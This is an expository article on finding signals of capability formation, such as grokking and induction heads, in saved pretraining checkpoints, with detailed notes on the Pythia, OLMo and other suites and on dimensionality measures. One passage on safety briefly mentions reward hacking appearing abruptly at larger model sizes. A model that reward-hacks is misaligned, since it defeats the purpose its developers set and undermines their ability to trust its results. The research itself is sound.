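# Detecting training-dynamics signals in the pretraining checkpoints of large language models

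## Checkpoints, events and signals in language model training

Researchers who study training dynamics examine a neural network throughout its training, not only when it is finished. For large language models, they use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They compute some quantity on each checkpoint, such as the number of dimensions that the model's internal representations occupy or the curvature of its loss, and look for a change when the model acquires an ability. Such changes are often easy to see in small models trained on artificial tasks, but they are much fainter in models pretrained on natural text, and sometimes researchers find none.

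### What a checkpoint holds

In pretraining a model reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every position outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_w(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

$w$ is the network's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in it. The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, so a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats at that position. After each batch of text, an optimizer shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The simplest update is $w_{s+1} = w_s - \eta\nabla\ell(w_s)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights $w_s$ at one step $s$, saved to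 disk.

The models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its hidden state, and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, through which tokens influence one another. At each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and brings in information from the ones it weights most. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares tokens to particles, with hidden states as their positions and attention as the force between them. Anyone with a checkpoint can run it, read every hidden state and attention pattern, or delete one head's output (called ablation) to see how much worse the predictions get.

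Many of the measures in this field come from a geometric picture in which every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there. Training then resembles, in Farid's image, a heavily damped marble sliding downhill. Curvature, the second derivative of the loss, measures how sharply the slope changes in a given direction. It is high across a narrow gorge and zero along a level valley floor. The Hessian is the matrix of all the second derivatives. A real model's map has as many dimensions as the model has weights, and along some of them the loss does not change, a property called degeneracy. Curvature describes degeneracy only in part. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, point out that a direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of distance has the same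 zero curvature at the bottom as a direction in which it never rises. The local learning coefficient, which a later section explains, is sensitive to the difference.

The loss is a poor guide to individual abilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the loss usually declines smoothly during training, while performance on particular tasks can jump. Much of this difference arises because the loss is averaged over all tokens. A new skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in ten thousand lowers the average by 0.0002 nats, which is too little to see on a loss curve.

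### Grokking

Two events have become the standard test cases because small models show them clearly. Grokking is the further of the two from ordinary language modelling. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the equations for division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12) and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps the network got nearly all its training equations right. It improved very little on the held-out equations until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect on them only after nearly a million steps. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize equations.

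Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what goes on during the wait. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs, about 3,800 sums. In the finished network they found a trigonometric algorithm. The network represents $a$ and $b$ as angles, combines them by rotation, and scores each candidate answer $c$ with approximately

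$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ runs over just five frequencies and the $\alpha_k$ are fitted constants. The five waves all peak together when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. For other values of $c$ they tend to cancel.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies they had identified to measure how far the algorithm had developed at earlier checkpoints. For "restricted loss", they removed every other frequency from the outputs and measured the loss. For "excluded loss", they removed the five and kept the rest. The network memorized the training sums up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through those sums). From then until epoch 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to depend on the five frequencies even for sums it had already memorized. Restricted loss began to fall in the same period. Test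 loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, well after the mechanism was in place, while weight decay, a constant pull toward smaller weights, removed the memorized answers.

Grokking depends on the setup. Nanda and colleagues found that training and test loss fall together when there is enough training data, and that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularizer. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Barez and colleagues warn that no study has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments carry over to pretraining, which differs in data size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. A model that sees most of its text once has much less opportunity to memorize first and generalize later.

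### Induction heads

The other event happens in ordinary language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position. The induction head can then attend to the position whose preceding token matches the current one, and raise the probability of the token at that position.

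For example, after the event, models are much better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it recurs in a paragraph from the opening of a Harry Potter novel. They are worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed every earlier "Mrs".

To determine when the event occurred, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, a rough measure of how much the model gains from more context. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed at that level. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also showed a small bump then,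 which is unusual because few single abilities are common enough in text to visibly affect the average loss. One-layer models showed none of these changes, since they have no second layer in which to form the pair of heads.

The matching timing doesn't prove that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning because, as Olsson and colleagues point out, the models may be learning at this point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several. Their interventions provide better evidence. They changed the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of the current and previous tokens, which removed the need for a separate previous-token head. Even one-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models without the usual feed-forward layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost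 all in-context learning. The causal evidence is considerably weaker for the large models, with up to 13 billion parameters, for which they had no ablations and about 15 checkpoints per run, compared with 200 for the small models.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that loss on a synthetic labelling task drops suddenly to near zero just as the induction circuit forms. It also describes ablations repeated across checkpoints. In the final network, cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output barely changed accuracy (99.99% to 99.98%), but earlier in training those heads had helped reduce the loss. Ablating a component at one checkpoint therefore may not show what it does at another.

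### What "phase transition" means here

Papers in this area often call such events phase transitions or phase changes. Olsson and colleagues tentatively compare theirs to ice melting. The comparison is loose because physicists define phase transitions for systems in or near equilibrium, and a network in training is far from equilibrium. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites Bahri and colleagues' caution that in deep learning the term is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime.

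Phase transitions have a well-defined mathematical form in Bayesian learning. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, study a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all weight settings instead of following one path through them. As the number of training examples grows, most of that probability can jump from a simple region with higher loss to a more complex one with lower loss. The paper calls the sudden drops in loss during ordinary training dynamical transitions, and describes the formal status of these transitions as elusive. It conjectures that a Bayesian transition underlies each one. In the toy model, the drops in loss come with jumps in estimated complexity, which fits the conjecture, but it remains unproven for language models.

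In practice, "phase transition" means a fast qualitative change, and how fast it looks depends partly on what one measures. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing scores, such as exact-match accuracy, can make steady improvement look like a leap. Barez and colleagues accept this argument for some reported cases but also point to sharp changes in continuous measures. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models.

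A model's behaviour and internals can change at different times. In grokking, a gradual internal change precedes a sudden change in behaviour. The language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, with about 3 million parameters, first learned pairs of adjacent tokens, then longer common phrases. It then developed previous-token heads, and only after those, induction heads. Previous-token heads are half of the induction circuit, so half of the circuit was forming before the whole circuit worked. A date for "the transition" therefore means little unless researchers say which change they are dating. In what follows, an *event* is the training step at which an ability or mechanism meets a stated criterion, and a *signal* is a change in a measured quantity that researchers take to mark an event.

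### Three uses for a row of checkpoints

In practice, researchers want to know whether they can use a measured quantity to tell when an ability forms, where in the model it forms, or whether it will form at all. This matters for AI safety because developers can test a model for dangerous abilities partway through training, but if abilities arrive abruptly, passing a test at one checkpoint is little evidence about the final model. Barez and colleagues make this argument directly, and Olsson and colleagues gave it as one motive for studying induction heads in detail. The evidence for this concern seems limited. Grokking and induction heads are harmless. Nanda and colleagues do cite a harmful jump, from work by Pan and colleagues, in which reward hacking (scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose) appeared when parameter counts rose by as little as 30%. But that jump occurred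 across models of different sizes, so checkpoints of a single run cannot show it.

The least demanding use of a signal is to describe a finished training run. The signal must coincide with an event dated by other means, and preferably do so again when training restarts from a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. For example, Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using only the geometry of the loss, then checked the stages against separate measures of behaviour and attention. They found similar divisions with other seeds.

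Components that change during the relevant window are only candidates for the mechanism. To test them, a researcher has to intervene, by ablating them or altering whether they can form, as Olsson and colleagues did. The mechanism may also be spread across many components. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually take on induction-like behaviour, their contributions roughly add up, and the sharp change appears only in the total.

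Forecasting is the use that matters most for safety and has the least support. A forecaster needs a precursor, meaning a signal that comes before its event, with enough lead (the number of training steps between them) to act on it. The forecaster must also compute the signal from checkpoints available at the time and decide in advance what will count as an alarm. The measures that Nanda and colleagues built do not qualify, even if they change before the event, because nobody could have known the five frequencies until the network had finished learning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the transition will come. Theory can sometimes predict the timing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of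 the context length, but this result was derived for a modified transformer on a task simple enough to analyse. For pretraining, Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, because researchers identified the precursor after training had ended and then traced it back through the saved checkpoints.

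## Choosing a checkpoint suite and knowing what it can resolve

A researcher using saved checkpoints can only tell which two checkpoints an event fell between. If an ability is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, it appeared somewhere in those 488 steps, but the saved weights don't show when. The choice of checkpoint suite (a published set of models with many checkpoints each) therefore limits what a study can find.

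### The public suites

The most prominent suite is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe eight sizes of transformer, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two runs of each size. One run uses the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other uses a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run has 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each run, at steps

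$$0,\ 1,\ 2,\ 4,\ 8,\ 16,\ 32,\ 64,\ 128,\ 256,\ 512,\ 1000,\ 2000,\ 3000,\ \dots,\ 143000$$

Pythia models of all sizes train on the same data in the same order. EleutherAI supplies software that reconstructs every batch, so a researcher who finds something odd at one step can look up the text used in it. The deduplicated Pile holds only about 207 billion tokens, so runs on it start a second pass near step 99,000, and a signal around that point may come from the repetition.

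Pythia has one run per size and data set. To find out how much runs vary, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained nine more runs at each of five small sizes on the standard Pile, with new seeds for both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. They also compare earlier multi-seed suites. Karamcheti and colleagues released ten GPT-2 runs across only two sizes, with 600 checkpoints per run, far more than Pythia has. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models but did not release the checkpoints.

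A newer suite, Parc, covers only the start of training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three architectures (a Pythia-style transformer, Mamba and RWKV) with six seeds each. Runs with the same seed get the same text at each step, whatever the architecture. Each run has 4,000 steps of 512 sequences, at 1,024 tokens per sequence, for a total of 2,097,152,000 tokens, the same number a Pythia model has processed by step 1,000. Parc has 73 checkpoints in that stretch, compared with Pythia's 12. Users would have to check whether induction heads form within so short a run, because Michaelov and colleagues measured word predictions, not attention heads.

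Pico-LM provides gradients, which most suites lack. A gradient contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the optimizer uses it to compute its update. Wang and Du (2026), in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, used gradient snapshots from four Pico models at 125 steps. The snapshots cover only three kinds of weight matrix in each of 12 layers, so they omit, for example, the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. For Pythia, Wang and Du had to subtract neighbouring checkpoints instead, which gives the sum of many optimizer updates rather than a gradient.

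OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus offer larger models and longer runs. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 3 and Apertus because both projects release their data and intermediate checkpoints. The models train on 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of text for their size. Wen and colleagues also loaded OLMo 3's saved optimizer state to resume training from a checkpoint for a single step. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which provides the worked example below, uses the two earlier OLMo generations.

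| Suite | Model sizes | Runs per size | Checkpoints | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | One on each version of the Pile | 154 per run, on the grid above | The Pile |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | Ten, counting the original | 154 per run, on the same grid | The Pile |
| GPT-2 runs of Karamcheti and colleagues | 124M, 355M | Five | 600 per run | OpenWebText |
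| Parc | 130M (Mamba), 160M (transformer), 169M (RWKV) | Six | 73 per run, over 4,000 steps | OpenWebText |
| Pico-LM | 11M, 65M, 181M, 570M | One | 125 per run, steps 1,000 to 125,000 | Derived from Dolma |
| OLMo and OLMo 2 | Up to 1B in Howe's study | One in Howe's study | Include 8 and 12 billion tokens (OLMo), 1 and 21 billion (OLMo 2) | Each generation has its own data pipeline |
| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B in the study by Wen and colleagues | One in that study | Include points 20 billion tokens apart, near 2.2 trillion | Its developers' released data |

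### Induction heads on the Pythia grid

Howe measured five Pythia runs, drawn from the 70M, 160M and 410M sizes and both versions of the Pile, and gave each checkpoint three scores. The previous-token score is the highest value of any attention head in the early layers, and the induction score is the highest value of any head in the model. Both measure how strongly a head shows the pattern. The third is a behavioural score, the "copy advantage", in nats, that a model gets when a sequence of random tokens repeats.

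The whole rise in the induction score and copy advantage falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000. At step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.019 and the copy advantage was 0.022 nats, both near zero, although the previous-token score had already reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline. At step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93 and the copy advantage was 9.7 nats, equivalent to a probability ratio of roughly 16,000.

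This is good evidence about order. The previous-token head was there at step 512 and the induction head wasn't, which fits what Olsson and colleagues found about how the circuit works. It is very weak evidence about the lead. Suppose the precursor is below its threshold at checkpoint $p^-$ and above it at the next one, $p^+$, and the event likewise falls between $e^-$ and $e^+$. Then the true lead $L$ satisfies

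$$e^- - p^+ \;<\; L \;<\; e^+ - p^-$$

If a previous-token score is below its threshold at step 256 and first crosses it by step 512, then $L$ is more than 0 and less than 744 steps. A forecaster would want to know whether $L$ is closer to 0 or to 744, but can't determine this from Pythia's checkpoints.

Howe also compared the previous-token score with an alarm based on the training loss, using whatever loss threshold worked best in hindsight. The previous-token score gave the earlier alarm in four of the five runs, and its alarm never came after the event, with leads of one to eight stages. Leads counted in checkpoints are hard to interpret on this grid because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. The checkpoint before step 512 is 256 steps back, while the one before step 8 is only four steps back.

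All five runs changed between the same two checkpoints. Howe considers this consistent with work by Aoyama and Wilcox, who predict the timing from training settings such as batch size and context length. Howe may well be right, but the agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run that formed its induction head at step 520 and one that formed it at step 990 would have the same date on this checkpoint grid. Howe acknowledges that checkpoint spacing limits the precision of the event times.

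The learning rate was also changing quickly. Pythia's schedule raises it in a straight line from zero to its peak over the first 1,430 steps (the warmup), then lowers it along a cosine curve. During warmup,

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\text{peak}}\cdot\frac{s}{1430}$$

so it stands at 36% of the peak at step 512 and 70% at step 1,000. It nearly doubles over exactly the interval in which induction appears. Anyone who sees a geometric quantity move between those two checkpoints therefore has two explanations for it, and the Pythia runs don't separate them.

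Howe then repeated the test on OLMo and OLMo 2, having fixed the minimum thresholds beforehand at a previous-token score of 0.10 for the precursor and a copy advantage of 2.0 nats for the event. At 8 billion tokens, OLMo had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copy advantage of 0.71 nats. Its copy advantage passed the threshold by 12 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 and a copy advantage of −0.14 nats. The ability was present at the next measured point, 21 billion tokens. The precursor came before the event in all seven runs, across three model families with different architectures and data. This is a decent replication but not an independent one, because Howe registered the predictions in a public repository and not with a third party.

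The OLMo 2 interval is 20 billion tokens wide, which makes the lead even less certain than in Pythia. Each configuration also has only one run, so public checkpoints can't show whether a run whose precursor forms early will also form its induction head early. Howe trained separate small models to test that, which a later section covers.

The first version of Howe's event criterion dated the event to the point where a run reached 50% of its own maximum score. This failed in one Pythia run, where a late outlier raised the maximum and shifted the date. Other studies could easily make the same mistake. An absolute criterion, such as 2.0 nats, does not depend on what happens later in training.

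### Learning rates, number formats and bad files

At any given step, all Pythia models have seen the same text, but their learning rates differ. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the 6.9B and 12B models. If some quantity changes sooner in a small model than in a large one, either the model's size or its learning rate could be responsible.

Two pairs of sizes share a peak learning rate: 410M and 1B at 0.0003, and 6.9B and 12B at 0.00012. However, the models in the first pair were trained in different number formats. According to a copy of EleutherAI's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, every model trained in fp16 except the 1B, which used bf16 because its loss spiked late in an fp16 run and did not recover. Both formats use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision. Only the 6.9B and 12B models match in both learning rate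 and number format, and they differ in size by less than a factor of two.

Within a single run, the learning-rate schedule matters most at the start. Wang and Du restricted their Pythia analysis to steps 4,000 to 73,000, where the learning rate changes by less than about 3% between neighbouring checkpoints. They also recomputed the correlations between their measures and model performance after subtracting each variable's linear fit to the learning rate. More studies should probably use this check because it takes little computation, though it can't remove a nonlinear dependence.

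Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) note in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that the published weights are in half precision (fp16), whatever format the training used. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring fp16 numbers are about 0.000015 apart. At step 1 of Pythia-70M, the learning rate is 0.001/1,430, or 0.0000007. Adam, Pythia's optimizer, at first moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which is about a twentieth of the gap between fp16 numbers, so many weights will look unchanged. Converting the files to 32-bit numbers before computing anything is sensible, but it does not restore the lost digits.

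Wang and Du had to discard steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 from their analysis of weight changes. They attribute the problem to noise from initialization, but rounding may also have contributed. Rounding affects small differences between two sets of weights much more than it affects measures that use a checkpoint's outputs, such as attention scores.

Some checkpoint files are wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the Pythia-1B checkpoint at step 116,000 appears to come from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 closely match each other but not those at step 116,000. A study that tracked the distance between neighbouring checkpoints would therefore find two large jumps, one on each side of this checkpoint. The file has been there since the first upload. Wang and colleagues excluded every measurement that used it and left the 1B model out of their comparisons across sizes. Michaelov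 and colleagues also found an outlier at step 256,000 in one of the larger GPT-2 runs.

Older results on Pythia may refer to different models with the same names. In April 2023, EleutherAI replaced the whole suite with retrained versions. In the first release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens, there were no checkpoints before step 1,000, and the minimum learning rate was inconsistent across sizes. At step 5,000, the original Pythia-160M had therefore been trained on twice as many tokens as the current version at the same step.

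### Steps, tokens and the time axis

How much a model improves per step varies over training. Between steps 512 and 1,000, a Pythia model goes from no measurable copying to nearly complete copying. Much later, thousands of steps can make a model worse. Wang and colleagues report that the training loss of Pythia-70M reaches its lowest point around step 50,000 and then rises. Howe saw the same model's induction score fall from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens (about step 32,000). Counting tokens instead of steps helps when batch sizes differ, but it doesn't align different model families, since induction appears before 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia and after 8 billion in OLMo.

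How precisely a checkpoint suite can date an event depends on the gap between checkpoints relative to how far training has gone. From step 1 to step 2,000, each Pythia checkpoint comes at about twice the step number of the last. By step 65,000, the gap of 1,000 steps is only 1.5% of the training so far. Checkpoints there are close enough together to date a change that Biderman and colleagues report at about that point, after which the larger models (2.8 billion parameters and up) do better on questions whose terms are frequent in the Pile. The early checkpoints are too sparse to date induction heads well, and they give limited coverage of other early circuits. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues that places several of these circuits between 2 and 10 billion tokens, where Pythia has only about five checkpoints.

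Some methods cannot use even those checkpoints. Wang and colleagues predict the next weight changes from the five preceding ones and exclude warmup from that history, so their first usable point is step 7,000. Wang and Du's window starts at step 4,000. Induction heads have formed by then, so finding no sharp change with either method is not evidence that their formation leaves no trace in the weights.

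Even closely spaced checkpoints may not show when a model acquires an ability. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B a few sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by one whose answer was not 4. The model answered 81% of such questions correctly at 2.17 trillion tokens, none at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. The gap between neighboring checkpoints is under 1% of the training so far. Accuracy on ten ordinary data sets stayed stable over pretraining, and a single further training step barely changed the model's answers, so random jitter from one update to the next is an unlikely explanation. Checkpoints every 40 billion tokens could have shown a steady 81% or a steady zero, depending on where the series started. For abilities like this, there may be no single step at which the model acquires them, and a study should at least require that an ability persist over several checkpoints before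 counting it as acquired.

The plot can mislead as well. Researchers often put training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. If $q$ is the measured quantity and $u=\ln s$, then

$$\frac{dq}{du} = s\,\frac{dq}{ds}$$

so the axis multiplies every slope by the step number, which flattens early changes and steepens late ones. Take the induction change, between steps 512 and 1,000. On a linear axis from 0 to 143,000 it fills 0.3% of the width and looks like a vertical wall. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 143,000 it fills 5.6%. A slow drift from step 50,000 to step 100,000 fills 35% of the linear axis but just 5.8% of the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic plot, a change over 488 steps and a change over 50,000 steps look about equally sudden.

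A logarithmic axis can even produce an apparent onset where there was none. Consider a quantity that approaches its final value exponentially, $q(s)=1-e^{-s/\tau}$. It rises fastest at the first step and slows down from then on. Plotted against $\ln s$, the same curve is flat at first, steep around $s=\tau$, and then flat again. This looks like a transition at $\tau$, although the quantity's growth is only continuing to slow smoothly there.

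*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* addresses this problem by looking for a transition on a linear axis. It reports an abrupt change in vocabulary statistics during the training of a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model on Shakespeare. A single model that small provides little evidence about pretraining at scale, but checking the linear axis is a good habit. A linear axis has the reverse problem, though, because almost anything that happens in Pythia's first 2,000 steps will look like a jump.

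### Matching the suite to the question

Most of these problems are avoidable if the question comes before the download.

1. Write down the event as an absolute criterion, and estimate when it happens from published dates or a quick behavioural test on a few checkpoints. Convert the estimate into steps for each candidate suite.

2. Find the checkpoints on either side and work out the range of possible leads from the inequality above. If the whole change sits between two neighbours, the suite can show order at best. For early events in small models it may be easier to train again than to keep searching. Pythia's warmup is 1% of a run, and EleutherAI publishes the configuration files and the data order, so a researcher could rerun the first 1,430 steps of the 70M model and save every tenth one. The rerun needs its own check against the published checkpoints, because a different machine may not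 reproduce the original exactly.

3. Choose the suite by what has to vary. Differences between runs call for PolyPythias or the GPT-2 runs, and differences between architectures for Parc. Pythia has the widest range of sizes, with the learning-rate problem attached. A question about gradients points to Pico-LM, provided that the three kinds of matrix it covers are the relevant ones. Behaviour after trillions of tokens leaves OLMo 3 and Apertus.

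4. Check the files. Compute the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and look for one that stands apart from both sides. Confirm which release the weights belong to, and list the checkpoints actually in the repository, since holdings change. Individual runs need a look too: van der Wal and colleagues flag two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, as outliers with spikes in their loss, and the seed-3 run is the largest Pythia model in Wang and Du's analysis.

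5. Plot the measured quantity against steps on both a linear and a logarithmic axis, with the learning rate underneath. Where the gap between checkpoints changes, as it does in Pythia after step 512, divide each change by the number of steps it covers.

Storage limits the choice further. Wang and colleagues report that the 154 checkpoints take up 24 gigabytes for Pythia-70M and 436 for Pythia-1.4B. At that rate, the 12B model would need about 3.7 terabytes. For the larger models, it is usually more practical to start with ten or fifteen checkpoints spread across training and then examine every available one around the change, though this will miss reversals as brief as the one in OLMo 3.

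## Measuring the dimensionality of representations across checkpoints

Dimensionality is one of the easiest geometric quantities to compute on a checkpoint because it requires only some text and a forward pass, with no gradients. A hidden state in Pythia-1.4B is a list of 2,048 numbers, so the hidden states for a few thousand texts form a cloud of points in a 2,048-dimensional space. The cloud may spread out in many directions or mostly in a few, and its shape changes during training.

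### From hidden states to a number

1. Choose a diagnostic set, a fixed collection of texts to use at every checkpoint. If the texts change between checkpoints, the result can change for that reason alone.

2. Choose a layer and a token position. A common choice is the last layer and the last token of each text, since the model computes its next-token prediction from that hidden state.

3. Run each text through the checkpoint and stack the chosen hidden states into a matrix $F$ with $M$ rows, one per text, and $d$ columns. Subtract each column's mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin.

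4. Compute the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ of $F$. They measure how far the cloud extends along a set of perpendicular directions, longest first.

5. Divide each singular value by their sum and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. This gives RankMe, an effective number of dimensions:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

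For singular values (1, 1, 1), every share is one third, the entropy is $\ln 3$ and RankMe is 3. For (8, 1, 1), the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and RankMe is about 1.9. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 3, but the points in the second are spread mostly along one direction.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a second version of the formula, which computes the shares from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $F^\top F/M$. These are the squared singular values divided by $M$, and squaring increases the largest direction's share. For example, the singular values (8, 1, 1) become eigenvalues in the proportion 64 to 1 to 1, and RankMe drops from 1.9 to 1.17. Either version works, but values from one aren't comparable with values from the other.

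The eigenvalue decay exponent, $\alpha$-ReQ, measures how steeply the same spectrum falls. If the $i$-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a plot of $\ln\lambda_i$ against $\ln i$ is close to a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer directions hold most of the variance. In 2,048 dimensions, an exact power law with $\alpha=1$ has a RankMe of about 280 (by the eigenvalue version), and one with $\alpha=2$ has a RankMe of about 5. Real spectra bend at both ends, so the fitted exponent depends on the range of $i$ used in the fit, which should be the same for all checkpoints.

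The exponent is better than RankMe for comparing models of different widths. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, increasing the width from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions raises RankMe from about 280 to about 430, although the shape of the spectrum hasn't changed.

### Choices that change the number

RankMe can't exceed the number of rows, because a matrix can't have more non-zero singular values than rows. The limit for 16 hidden states is therefore 16, or 15 if they are centred. A script can easily run into this limit by mistake, since 16 is an ordinary batch size and the one Li and colleagues use. If it centred each batch, computed its RankMe and averaged the results, instead of pooling all the rows first, it could return a nearly flat line just below 15 even if the model's real dimensionality doubled.

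Having more rows than dimensions does not remove the problem entirely. For a Gaussian cloud that extends equally in all $d$ directions, random-matrix theory gives

$$\text{RankMe} \approx d\,e^{-d/2M} \qquad (M \ge d)$$

for the eigenvalue version. With $d$ = 2,048, the estimate is about 1,240 from 2,048 rows and 1,910 from 15,000. Hidden states are much less evenly spread than this, so the size of the error will differ, but a simple check is to recompute RankMe from half of the rows. Li and colleagues say that the measures need around 10,000 samples.

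Centring can matter even more. If hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions and share an offset of length 30 in a separate direction, RankMe is 100 after centring. Without centring, it is 2.2, because the offset accounts for 900 of the 1,000 units of squared length. A change in the shared offset during training would then look like a collapse or an expansion.

Token position and sequence length also affect the result. The hidden state at position 512 can contain information from 511 earlier tokens, while the hidden state at position 16 can draw on only 15. Short texts mostly end in a full stop, while truncated ones usually break off mid-sentence, so a set with many short texts has many rows for the same final token. Taking several tokens from each text adds rows with little extra compute, but it mixes variation within texts with variation between them.

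Some tokens have hidden states far longer than the rest, and a single one can dominate the spectrum. If 2,000 hidden states vary equally in 100 directions and one is then made 100 times as long as the others, the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, another measure of the effective number of dimensions, falls from 100 to about 1.4. To prevent this, Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, discard the first 16 positions of each document, the last position, and any token whose hidden state is more than eight times the median length. They also leave out the final layer because it is closely related to the vocabulary.

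### Collapse, expansion and compression in OLMo 2 and Pythia

Li and colleagues tracked both measures through the pretraining of OLMo 2 (1B and 7B) and of Pythia models from 160M to 12B. They computed the measures from the last-layer representations of the last token in each of 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text.

Li and colleagues found three phases. RankMe first drops quickly, while the learning rate is still rising. At step 1,000, about 5 billion tokens into training, OLMo 2 7B continued story openings with loops such as "dark, dark, dark". RankMe then grows two- to threefold in the second phase, which they call entropy-seeking. In the third, which they call compression-seeking, RankMe falls again and $\alpha$-ReQ rises as the variance concentrates in the leading directions. The loss falls almost steadily throughout. OLMo 2 7B expands and compresses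 again late in training, so a run can have more than three phases. Li and colleagues mark the boundaries on plots but don't list the steps, so looking for the phases in another run requires choosing a criterion, such as the first minimum of RankMe and the maximum after it.

To relate the phases to memorization, they compared Pythia models from 1B to 12B with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. Their memorization score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that a Pythia model and the ∞-gram model assign to answers from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The score rose during expansion, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. In 89% of cases the matching stretch was five tokens or shorter, so the score mostly reflects common short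 phrases and gives little evidence of whether a model can recite long passages.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose through both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself, rose abruptly around the time the memorization score levelled off, and most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends on combining information over longer contexts, which the model learns to do later.

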